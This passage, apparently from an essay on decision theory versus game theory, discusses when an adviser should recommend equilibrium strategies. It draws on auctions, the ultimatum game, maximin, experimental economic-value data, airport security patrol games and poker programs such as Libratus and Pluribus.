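Roth and Schoumaker (1983) continued the debate in the journal the following year with *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, which reconsidered some of the issues and briefly discussed empirical results. An adviser needs evidence of that kind. For instance, an adviser who had seen the results of Roth and colleagues' lottery-ticket experiments would tell the bargainer with the larger prize not to reveal its value.

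### Forecasting an opponent who is forecasting you

The best-known objection to Kadane and Larkey comes from a 1991 textbook by the economist Roger Myerson, which Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, quotes at length. It goes like this:

1. To assign probabilities to the opponents' choices, a player tries to imagine being in their position.
2. The opponents can't choose well until they have assigned probabilities to the player's own choices.
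3. So the player has to work out what an intelligent person would expect the player to do, which is the problem the player started with.
4. The only way out is to solve everybody's decision problem at once, as equilibrium analysis does.

If opponents reason without limit, this is a good argument against forecasting their play by reflection alone. But an adviser who has watched 25 people play the game can forecast by counting their choices. And if most people stop after a step or two of reasoning, the adviser can stop one step later. A level-2 player assumes a level-1 opponent, so they have a definite forecast, right or wrong, and avoid the circular reasoning.

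Wang defends another approach, called mirroring, in which the player imitates the opponent's analysis while allowing for the opponent's doing the same. Wang applies it to a convoy commander choosing a route past roadside bombs. The commander asks where the insurgents would put the bombs, given their guess about the route and their knowledge that the commander is guessing too. The commander then assigns a probability to each placement and takes the route with the lowest expected damage. Mirroring doesn't assume common knowledge, since the commander may be unsure what the insurgents value, but a player who uses it still accepts much of Myerson's argument. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) reports that mirroring leads to the same bid as equilibrium in an auction with two bidders. The bids can differ when there are three or more bidders, because a bidder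 may expect one rival to bid high and also think that another rival expects that same rival to bid low.

### Prescribing for one side and describing the other

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard mathematician who helped found decision analysis, wrote one of the first game theory textbooks with Duncan Luce in 1957 but later moved away from equilibrium. He separated three questions: how perfectly rational people would decide (normative), how real people do decide (descriptive), and how real people could decide better (prescriptive). In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003), he wrote that game theory takes a "jointly normative approach", which assumes that everybody is ideally rational. His own approach was asymmetric, advising one party on the assumption that the others don't receive the advice and describing how those others are likely to behave. Zeckhauser (2017), in *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility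 to Rationality*, explains that a negotiation then becomes an ordinary decision problem in which other people's choices take the place of chance events such as the outcome of an operation.

The ultimatum game, which Raiffa analyzed both ways, shows how equilibrium advice can differ from advice based on how people are likely to respond. The equilibrium advice to a proposer with $100 is to offer a dollar or less. Suppose that four responders in five would reject $1 and one in six would reject $40. Offering $1 then earns the proposer about $20 on average, and offering $40 earns $50. The proposer's adviser doesn't need to know whether responders reject the dollar out of foolishness or pride.

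Raiffa also studied a sale in which buyer and seller each submit a sealed price and trade only if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. People tended to exaggerate more than was good for them. The more one side exaggerates, the more the other gains by being honest, so an adviser has to know how much exaggeration to expect from the other side. Raiffa concluded that ordinary haggling might work better.

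James Sebenius, who worked with Raiffa, described the wider field in *Negotiation Analysis* (1992). Advice to one side need not assume that the other side is fully rational in the game-theoretic sense, or that everyone knows the whole game. Negotiation analysts therefore put less emphasis on finding a unique equilibrium. They ask how each possible move would change which agreements the parties think are possible, and what distribution of outcomes would likely follow. They also look for gains that both sides are about to miss, since an equilibrium can easily leave such gains unrealized.

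### Bidders and attackers

Michael Rothkopf, a specialist in auctions, joined the 1982 debate with *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983), which proposed models of competitors who follow rational analysis only in part. Rothkopf's *Decision Analysis: The Right Tool for Auctions* (2007) went further, arguing that for bidders in standard sealed-bid auctions, decision theory "dominates game theory". These auctions aren't games of complete information, because bidders rarely know what the item is worth to each other, but an adviser still has to decide whether to recommend an equilibrium strategy.

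In an example from the textbook chapter *Auctions* (2015), Bonnie and Clyde bid for a first edition that is worth $150 to Bonnie, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bonnie thinks the book's value to Clyde is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, and that he will bid about 90 percent of that value on average. Her best bid is the x that maximizes (150 − x) · F(x), where F(x) is her probability of winning with a bid of x. That bid is about $75.

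Equilibrium gives the same advice here, although it rests on a quite different forecast of Clyde's bid. If both values come from that same range, each bidder bids half their value in equilibrium, so Bonnie bids $75 and expects to win three times in four. Under Bonnie's own forecast, $75 wins only 42 percent of the time. The advice is the same because Bonnie's chance of winning rises almost in proportion to the bid under both forecasts. If Bonnie learned that Clyde never bids more than $60, though, the best bid would be just over $60, and following equilibrium would waste almost $15. So Rothkopf is right that a bidder with a reliable forecast can't lose, on average, by using it, but the bidder may gain nothing over equilibrium.

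In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an adviser can recommend bidding one's true value without forecasting the other bids, because it is a dominant strategy. Equilibrium theorists and their critics both give this advice.

Adversarial risk analysis applies the one-sided approach to opponents who mean harm. As Banks and colleagues describe it, an adviser to someone defending a target proceeds roughly as follows:

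1. Set down the defender's own utility for each combination of defense, attack and outcome, with the defender's probabilities for the outcomes.
2. Put probability distributions on what the attacker wants, believes and expects the defender to do.
3. Draw one possible attacker at random from these distributions and work out that attacker's best choice. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which each attack comes out best is the forecast.
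4. Recommend the defense with the highest expected utility against that forecast.

The adviser can also be unsure whether the attacker decides by seeking an equilibrium, by reasoning one or two steps, or by rule of thumb. Banks and colleagues raise many objections to equilibrium, including that terrorists don't disclose their preferences, so it is unrealistic to treat those preferences as common knowledge, and that a defender who prepares for the most damaging attack may overspend if the attackers are less ruthless or less calculating. They admit that none of these objections is decisive and that their own methods take a lot of work.

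Forecasting an opponent's play also depends on judgments that may be poor. In his memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002), Raiffa recalls asking engineers and marketing specialists for ranges that should have contained the true value half the time but did so only about a third of the time. An adviser who is that overconfident about an opponent will recommend too many deviations from equilibrium, which is a practical reason to want a strategy that works without a forecast.

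### The minimax guarantee

In a two-person zero-sum game, such a strategy exists. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y).

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Their common value, v, is called the value of the game. Every equilibrium strategy guarantees its player's value. In equilibrium the second player chooses a best response, which in a zero-sum game is whatever hurts the first player most. The first player's equilibrium payoff is therefore the lowest that strategy can give, and a mistake by the opponent can only raise the payoff or leave it unchanged.

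In a two-player zero-sum game, the adviser can recommend an equilibrium strategy without knowing anything about the opponent. Having several equilibria causes no difficulty, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may not profit much from bad opponents. Suppose someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The equilibrium mix in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against this person, while always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Kadane and Larkey's advice is better for one round if the player is confident of the forecast. Over many rounds the opponent may notice the pattern, as Anderson and colleagues warned about their improved serving strategies for tennis.

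In *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler used examples to question the maximin guarantee even in zero-sum games, when play has several stages. One difficulty is that a guarantee calculated before the game may not hold partway through it. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose left or right after a coin toss that only Ann sees. On heads, Bob pays Ann $4 if their choices match. On tails, Ann's choice doesn't count, and Bob pays her $2 if he chose left. Before the toss, Ann's maximin plan is to choose left a quarter of the time on heads, which is worth $1.50 on average whatever Bob does. But once the coin has landed heads, that plan guarantees her only $1 on average, while choosing left half the time would guarantee $2. The plan is still a best response if Bob plays his equilibrium strategy, so Ann has no reason to change it if she trusts him to do that.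 But if she chose the plan for safety, she has reason to switch.

### Why equilibrium isn't safe in other games

Outside zero-sum games, the opponent's best response maximizes the opponent's own payoff, which need not minimize the player's. A player's equilibrium payoff is still at least the amount the player could guarantee whatever the opponent does. But the equilibrium strategy may not guarantee that amount, because an opponent who departs from equilibrium can leave the player with less.

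Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game is a good example. The row player earns 320 cents at Top–Left, 80 at Bottom–Right and 40 otherwise, and in equilibrium plays Top half the time. If Row instead plays Top with probability t, Row's expected payoff is 40 + 280t against Left and 80 − 40t against Right. These are equal at t = 1/8, so that is the maximin mix, and it earns 75 cents whatever Column does. In cents, Row's strategies compare as follows:

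| Row's strategy | Against Left | Against Right | Column in equilibrium (12.5% Left) | Column as observed (16% Left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium: Top 50%** | 180 | 60 | 75 | 79.2 |
| **Maximin: Top 12.5%** | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| **Always Top** | 320 | 40 | 75 | 84.8 |

All three strategies earn 75 if Column plays the equilibrium mix, but Row's equilibrium mix can earn as little as 60 if Column doesn't. Harsanyi called games like this unprofitable, because the players' equilibrium payoffs are no higher than what they could guarantee themselves. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, report that Harsanyi thought it rational to play maximin in such games, even though he defended game theory against Kadane and Larkey. Aumann and Maschler also leaned toward maximin, and Aumann wrote in 1985 that "it is hard to see why the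 players would use their equilibrium strategies."

Jörn Rothe proposes a compromise for players who are unsure whether the opponent is rational. Each strategy is scored by a weighted average of its payoff against a rational opponent and its worst-case payoff, where the weight on the first is the chance that the opponent is rational. In the 320-cent game, however, the rule picks maximin even if the chance of an irrational opponent is one in a thousand. Every strategy earns Row 75 against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, so only their worst-case payoffs differ.

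Rothe's case for maximin assumes that the player has no theory or data to go on, and an adviser to Row has both. The data favor Top only narrowly, since one fewer column player choosing Left would have reversed this. But the logit quantal response and cognitive hierarchy models both predict even more Left than the data show, so they favor Top too. The best advice to Row was to play Top every time, which earned 84.8 cents. Against the observed play, the equilibrium mix earned about 4 cents more than maximin, but only because it uses Top more often. If Left had come up 10 percent of the time, the equilibrium mix would have earned 72 cents.

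Playing safe earned the column player less than the equilibrium strategy did. Column's maximin strategy is an even mix, which earns 60 cents on average whatever Row does. Since 96 percent of row players chose Top, the equilibrium mix earned an average of 73.8 cents, and always playing Right earned 78.4.

Maximin also has little to offer a bidder who, like Bonnie, pays what she bids. Clyde might always outbid her, so every bid up to $150 has the same worst case, a payoff of zero, and the rule gives her no way to distinguish sensible bids from silly ones. Raiffa gave maximin a more modest role. When a player knows too little about the other side's payoffs to calculate an equilibrium, working out what she can guarantee herself is a starting point for further judgment.

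### Maximin players against equilibrium players

Hargreaves Heap and Seven asked whether people who always play maximin do worse than people who always play equilibrium strategies. An old argument in economics, which they trace to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, holds that competition weeds out anyone who doesn't maximize. Their first counterexample is a game in which both players face these payoffs:

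| Own choice | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **B** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **C** | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose A half the time and B and C a quarter each. The maximin strategy is to choose B five eighths of the time and C three eighths. It guarantees 5.5 on average, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2.5. Two equilibrium players earn an average of 5.75 each, and two maximin players earn 6.125. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. So a group of maximin players would do well, and equilibrium players couldn't displace them.

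Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that if one player has at least three actions and the other at least two, there is a whole range of payoffs for which two maximin players both earn more than they would in any equilibrium. This can't happen when each player has only two actions. Among symmetric games with three actions, neither maximin nor equilibrium play does better on balance, considering only pure strategies and the ranking of payoffs.

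They also describe a game with two equilibria in which each player can guarantee a payoff of 2. If each player picks one of the two equilibrium strategies at random, they often choose strategies from different equilibria and get nothing, and their average payoff is 1.75. Advising a client to play an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other player has in mind can therefore leave the client worse off than playing the strategy that guarantees 2.

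None of this makes maximin the best advice to one person. Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare people who each follow a fixed rule, but an adviser can recommend any strategy. Choosing B every time against a maximin player in the game above earns 7.625, compared with 6.125 from maximin and 5.625 from the equilibrium mix.

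## What equilibrium advice earns against real opponents

Hargreaves Heap and Seven compared maximin and equilibrium players in theory, but experimenters have recorded how thousands of people play, so we can calculate what a player following different kinds of advice would have earned against them. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that a normative theory must produce strategies "at least as good as what people can do without them." Camerer and colleagues made this standard measurable by defining a theory's economic value as how much more a player would have earned by best-responding to the theory's forecast than subjects earned on average.

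### Economic value

Let p(b) be the share of opponents who chose action b, r(a) the share of subjects in the client's role who chose a, and a* the best response to the theory's forecast. The theory's economic value is

Σ_b p(b) · u(a*, b) − Σ_a Σ_b r(a) · p(b) · u(a, b).

If the players are already in equilibrium, every action they use is a best response to p, so the second term is at its maximum. Equilibrium theory then predicts p correctly and recommends one of those same actions, so its value is exactly zero. Equilibrium advice can add value only when people depart from equilibrium and the equilibrium strategy is still a good response to what they do.

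Equilibrium theory can predict play badly and still give excellent advice. In the game from Costa-Gomes and colleagues where the equilibrium forecast for column players scored worse than a coin toss, 92 percent of row players chose their dominant strategy. Against them, Left earned a column player 65.5 points on average and Right earned 35.6. Column players averaged 54.7 because 36 percent of them chose Right. The equilibrium advice was to play Left, the better choice, which earned almost 11 points more than that average.

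Equilibrium advice can also do badly. In the traveler's dilemma with the 5-cent penalty, a player who followed it would have earned about 73 cents less than the average player.

Camerer and colleagues calculated the economic value of two theories in the five data sets they had used to test forecasts. The "perfect forecast" column shows what a player who knew the opponents' actual frequencies would have gained, and the percentages are shares of that gain:

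| Data set | Subjects earned | Perfect forecast adds | Nash adds | Cognitive hierarchy adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stahl and Wilson's matrix games** | 195 | 48 | 5 (10%) | 13 (26%) |
| **Cooper and van Huyck's matrix games** | 586 | 78 | 30 (39%) | 55 (71%) |
| **Costa-Gomes and colleagues' matrix games** | 264 | 42 | 15 (35%) | 22 (52%) |
| **22 games with mixed equilibria** | 328 | 380 | −17 (−4%) | 132 (35%) |
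| **Market entry games** | 118 | 58 | 2 (3%) | 10 (17%) |

Advice based on the Nash forecast usually beat the subjects' own judgment, but it raised their earnings by only 2 to 6 percent in the four sets where it helped. Advice based on the cognitive hierarchy forecast raised them by 7 to 40 percent.

In the entry games, equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model forecast play equally well, but the cognitive hierarchy model's advice earned five times as much. Near equilibrium, entering and staying out earn almost the same, so advice is profitable only if it predicts whether too many or too few players will enter. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts the excess entry into small markets and the shortfall in large ones.

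The loss in the games with mixed equilibria is harder to interpret. Under the Nash forecast, every action in the client's own mix has the same expected payoff, so an adviser who relies on it has no reason to choose one over another. In the matching pennies game with the 320-cent payoff, Top earned 0.4 cents more than the average row player, and Bottom earned 10.8 cents less. A figure like −4 percent therefore depends on how the analyst chooses among these tied actions.

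### Guarding eight gates

These calculations apply advice to old data from games in which nobody was following it. Airport security researchers instead tested recommended strategies against new opponents. Since August 2007, software based on game theory has helped schedule security patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. The defender commits to a random patrol plan, and an attacker may watch the patrols before choosing a target. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first.

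The original software chose the best plan against a perfectly rational attacker. That plan counts as equilibrium advice. In general, committing first can change the best strategy, but *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a condition on how the defender can assign guards, the defender's best plan to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a class of games that includes the airport's, that strategy is unique.

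Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested such plans with a game in which three guards protect eight gates, like the airport's eight terminals. The attacker sees each gate's chance of having a guard, and the rewards and penalties for both sides, then opens one gate. If a guard covers gate i with probability x_i, the defender's expected payoff from an attack there is

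x_i · R_i + (1 − x_i) · P_i,

where R_i is the defender's reward for catching the attacker and P_i the penalty for missing. The attacker's expected payoff has the same form.

One of their payoff structures shows what can go wrong. At gate 6, the attacker wins 1 point by getting through and loses 10 if caught, while the defender loses 6 if the attack succeeds. The rational-attacker plan puts no guard there, because it makes every other gate worth about 1 point to the attacker too. The alternative plan is a best response to attackers who make quantal response errors. The expected payoffs at four of the gates are:

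| Gate | Rational-attacker plan: attacker | Rational-attacker plan: defender | Quantal response plan: attacker | Quantal response plan: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 | −4.5 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| **2** | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| **4** | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| **6** | 1.0 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −3.9 |

Under the rational-attacker plan, the defender hopes for an attack on gate 2. This is reasonable in theory because guarding gate 2 very slightly less would make it the attacker's single best choice. But an attacker who barely notices the difference might choose any gate. If attackers choose at random among the eight, the plan earns about −0.3 points, slightly worse than the maximin plan, which earns about −0.2 at every gate. The quantal response plan gives attackers a clearly stronger incentive to choose the gates where an attack suits the defender. It earns about 2.2 if attackers err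 as the model assumes.

Yang and colleagues tested ten plans on each of seven payoff structures, with at least 80 online workers playing each combination. Their quantal response plans, which used error sizes estimated earlier from other players' choices, earned significantly more than maximin in all seven structures and more than the rational-attacker plan in six, with no significant difference in the seventh. About two thirds of the attackers chose a gate other than the one a rational attacker would pick. Maximin generally had the highest worst-case payoff, and the rational-attacker plan had one of the lowest.

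Pita, Jain and colleagues ran a similar experiment with engineering students, who earned or lost 15 cents a point (*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, 2010). In one structure, the rational-attacker plan should have earned 0.39 points. Against students who knew the exact plan, it earned −2.19, and the maximin plan would have earned more whichever gate they attacked. A plan that allowed for attackers choosing any gate within 2.5 points of the best, and for people's tendency to assume that guards are spread evenly, earned −0.33. These results exaggerate the typical harm, because the researchers picked three of their four structures so that small departures from the attacker's best choice would hurt the defender. Even so, in one of those three, the rational-attacker plan beat all the original rivals when students knew the plan. A retuned rival later did slightly better, earning −1.35 against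 −1.50.

The fourth structure was zero-sum, so the rational-attacker plan was also the maximin plan. No other plan did better when students knew the exact plan they faced. But when they had seen only five rounds of patrols, a plan that exploited their assumption that guards were evenly spread earned significantly more.

These alternative plans need a model of the opponent, and data on real attackers are scarce. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, avoided the model by adding one constraint to the rational-attacker plan. The constraint is that when the attacker departs from the best choice, the defender loses no more from it than the attacker does. In tests with 363 online workers playing 8,823 games, this plan did at least as well as the quantal response plan in over 90 percent of 104 payoff structures.

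A better model then won back the lead. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, assumed that attackers don't calculate expected payoffs but simply add up what they see:

−9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty (a negative number).

The weights, estimated from 33 people's choices, imply that ten more percentage points of guarding deter an attacker as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points or raising the penalty by 6.6. A plan based on this formula, again with quantal response errors, beat the one-constraint plan in 13 of 22 new structures and lost in one. When the researchers gave the one-constraint plan the same formula and tuned it, the quantal response plan won in five structures and lost in three.

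Nguyen and colleagues also tested the formula with people who know about security, recruiting current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. These participants were more rational than the online workers, but the plan based on the formula still earned significantly more against them than the plan that assumed a rational attacker.

Most of these attackers chose gates for small sums of money and had little chance to learn from one attack to the next. A real attacker who fails at one gate may try another. Kar, Fang and colleagues argue in *A Game of Thrones* that existing models, which learn from attackers' past choices, don't account for attackers adapting, and that this badly hurts the defender when the game repeats.

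### Exploiting without being exploited

Any strategy that profits from an opponent's habit can lose if the opponent changes it. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, always playing paper earns 0.25 a round if a win is worth 1 and a loss costs 1. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses 1 a round. To avoid a net loss, the habit must therefore last at least four rounds for every round of scissors that follows. Playing paper only slightly more often than in equilibrium reduces the gain and the risk in the same proportion, so the habit must still last just as long.

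In two-player zero-sum games, a player can exploit an opponent without giving up the equilibrium guarantee by risking only what the opponent has already given away. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out such methods in 2015. They count as "gifts" any choices that lose on average even against the equilibrium strategy, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker. A player who has gained 5 from gifts can risk up to 5 on exploiting the opponent and still be sure of at least the value of the game on average. There are no gifts in rock-paper-scissors, because every choice breaks even against the equilibrium mix.

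Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, found a method that doesn't need gifts. It applies to symmetric zero-sum games, where neither side has an advantage, repeated for T rounds. The equilibrium strategy never loses on average but may never win either. An ordinary learning algorithm can win an amount proportional to T from a weak opponent, but may lose an amount proportional to √T to a strong one. The new method keeps the large possible gain and limits the expected loss to a constant, even if the player sees only their own payoffs:

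1. In each round, follow a learning algorithm with a small probability α, and otherwise play the equilibrium strategy.
2. Keep a running estimate of how much the best fixed strategy would have gained over the equilibrium strategy.
3. When the estimate passes a set threshold, double α and restart the learning algorithm.
4. Continue until α reaches 1 or the match ends.

The doubling makes the method safe. One unit here is the gap between the best and worst payoffs in a single round. On average, the player can lose at most 1 unit in the first phase, which ends early only if the player has won at least 1. In the second phase, both the maximum average loss and the winnings needed to end early are 2 units, in the third they are 4, and they keep doubling. Winnings from earlier phases cover all but 1 unit of the possible loss in the current phase. In rock-paper-scissors, the player's average loss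 over the whole match is therefore at most the difference between one win and one loss.

This safety makes the method slow to exploit an opponent. In a match of 10,000 rounds against the rock-heavy opponent, α would start at about 1/445, and it would take roughly 7,000 rounds of evidence to justify doubling it. The method would win almost nothing, while a person who counted the opponent's choices could start playing paper within a hundred rounds, at some risk. The guarantee of large gains also assumes that the opponent's play doesn't react to the player's. The equilibrium strategy must also use every action, because a player can't safely learn the payoff of an action the strategy leaves out. If the strategy leaves some actions out, the method can still profit from the ones it uses.

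### Poker

Equilibrium play can beat real opponents in poker, although it only breaks even on average in rock-paper-scissors. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by almost 15 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Libratus played an approximation of an equilibrium and didn't try to model the professionals' mistakes. When they found weaknesses by betting amounts it had no prepared reply to, it computed better replies overnight. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and it is so complicated that even experts make many choices that lose against an equilibrium strategy. A player who only tries to avoid being exploited can therefore profit from those mistakes without looking for them.

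With three or more players, the guarantee disappears even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two collects 1 from each of them. If all three choose at random, that is an equilibrium and everyone breaks even on average. Now suppose Bob always shows heads and Carol always shows tails. Whatever Ann shows, she matches one of them and pays 1 to the other. If she still chooses at random, this is also an equilibrium, because neither Bob nor Carol would gain by switching. Ann plays the same strategy in both equilibria, but earns 0 on average in the first and −1 in the second.

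Brown and Sandholm built a program for six-player poker, Pluribus, which played 10,000 hands in 2019 at tables with five professionals and won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. It learned its strategy by playing against copies of itself and didn't adapt to its opponents' habits. No theorem guarantees that such self-play reaches an equilibrium with six players, or that an equilibrium strategy would be safe. The result is good evidence for strategies learned this way in poker, where the rules forbid players to cooperate, but it isn't evidence that equilibrium advice is safe in multiplayer games generally.

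### When to recommend an equilibrium strategy

The case for recommending an equilibrium strategy is strongest in a two-player zero-sum game against an opponent who can adapt. The minimax guarantee protects the client, and a skilled opponent may offer little to exploit. Receivers in men's professional tennis, for example, were very close to equilibrium. If the opponent has a known habit and can't react, as with attackers who had seen only a few patrols, a strategy that exploits the habit earns more, even in a zero-sum game.

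Dominance is a good reason to give equilibrium advice even when the game isn't zero-sum. A client with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. If only the opponent has one, the client just needs to predict that the opponent will play it, as 92 percent did in the game where Left earned column players almost 11 points more than they averaged. This reasoning fails if the opponent cares about more than the payoffs in the table, as many people do in a prisoner's dilemma.

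Equilibrium advice works better against people who have experience with the particular game. Guesses in the two-thirds game fall toward 0 as a group repeats it, so choosing a very low number becomes good advice. General skill at games isn't enough. In Camerer and colleagues' data, 136 game theorists guessed 19.1 on average, so the target was about 13 and the equilibrium choice of 0 would have missed it. Experience also helps less when mistakes cost little. In the repeated traveler's dilemma with the low penalty, people still claimed close to the maximum in the later rounds.

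Equilibrium advice is risky when a game has several equilibria, unless they are interchangeable, as they are in two-player zero-sum games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that equilibria are also interchangeable in security games, so a defender needn't guess which one the attacker will play. The stag hunt's equilibria aren't interchangeable. Suppose that hunting stag has a payoff of 1 if everyone does it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always has a payoff of 0.4. With an average of 1.5 thinking steps, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 89 percent of people will hunt stag in pairs but only 11 percent in groups of three. Hunting stag is an equilibrium strategy in both cases, but its average payoff would be 0.89 in a pair and about 0.01 in a group of three.

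Outside zero-sum games, an adviser with no data on the opponent can do better than assume perfect rationality, so a lack of data is a weaker reason to choose equilibrium than it seems. Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy forecasts used no data from the games being advised on, yet advice based on them earned more than advice based on Nash forecasts in all five sets. The patrol plan with one added constraint needed no data on attackers.

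The most useful check is how the client fares if the opponent makes a mistake that barely lowers the opponent's own payoff. An attacker who chose the unguarded gate 6 instead of gate 2 lost nothing, but that choice left the defender almost 12 points worse off. In a zero-sum game, such a mistake can't hurt the client. In other games, the equilibrium strategy may be good advice only if the opponent has a strong reason to play the equilibrium too.
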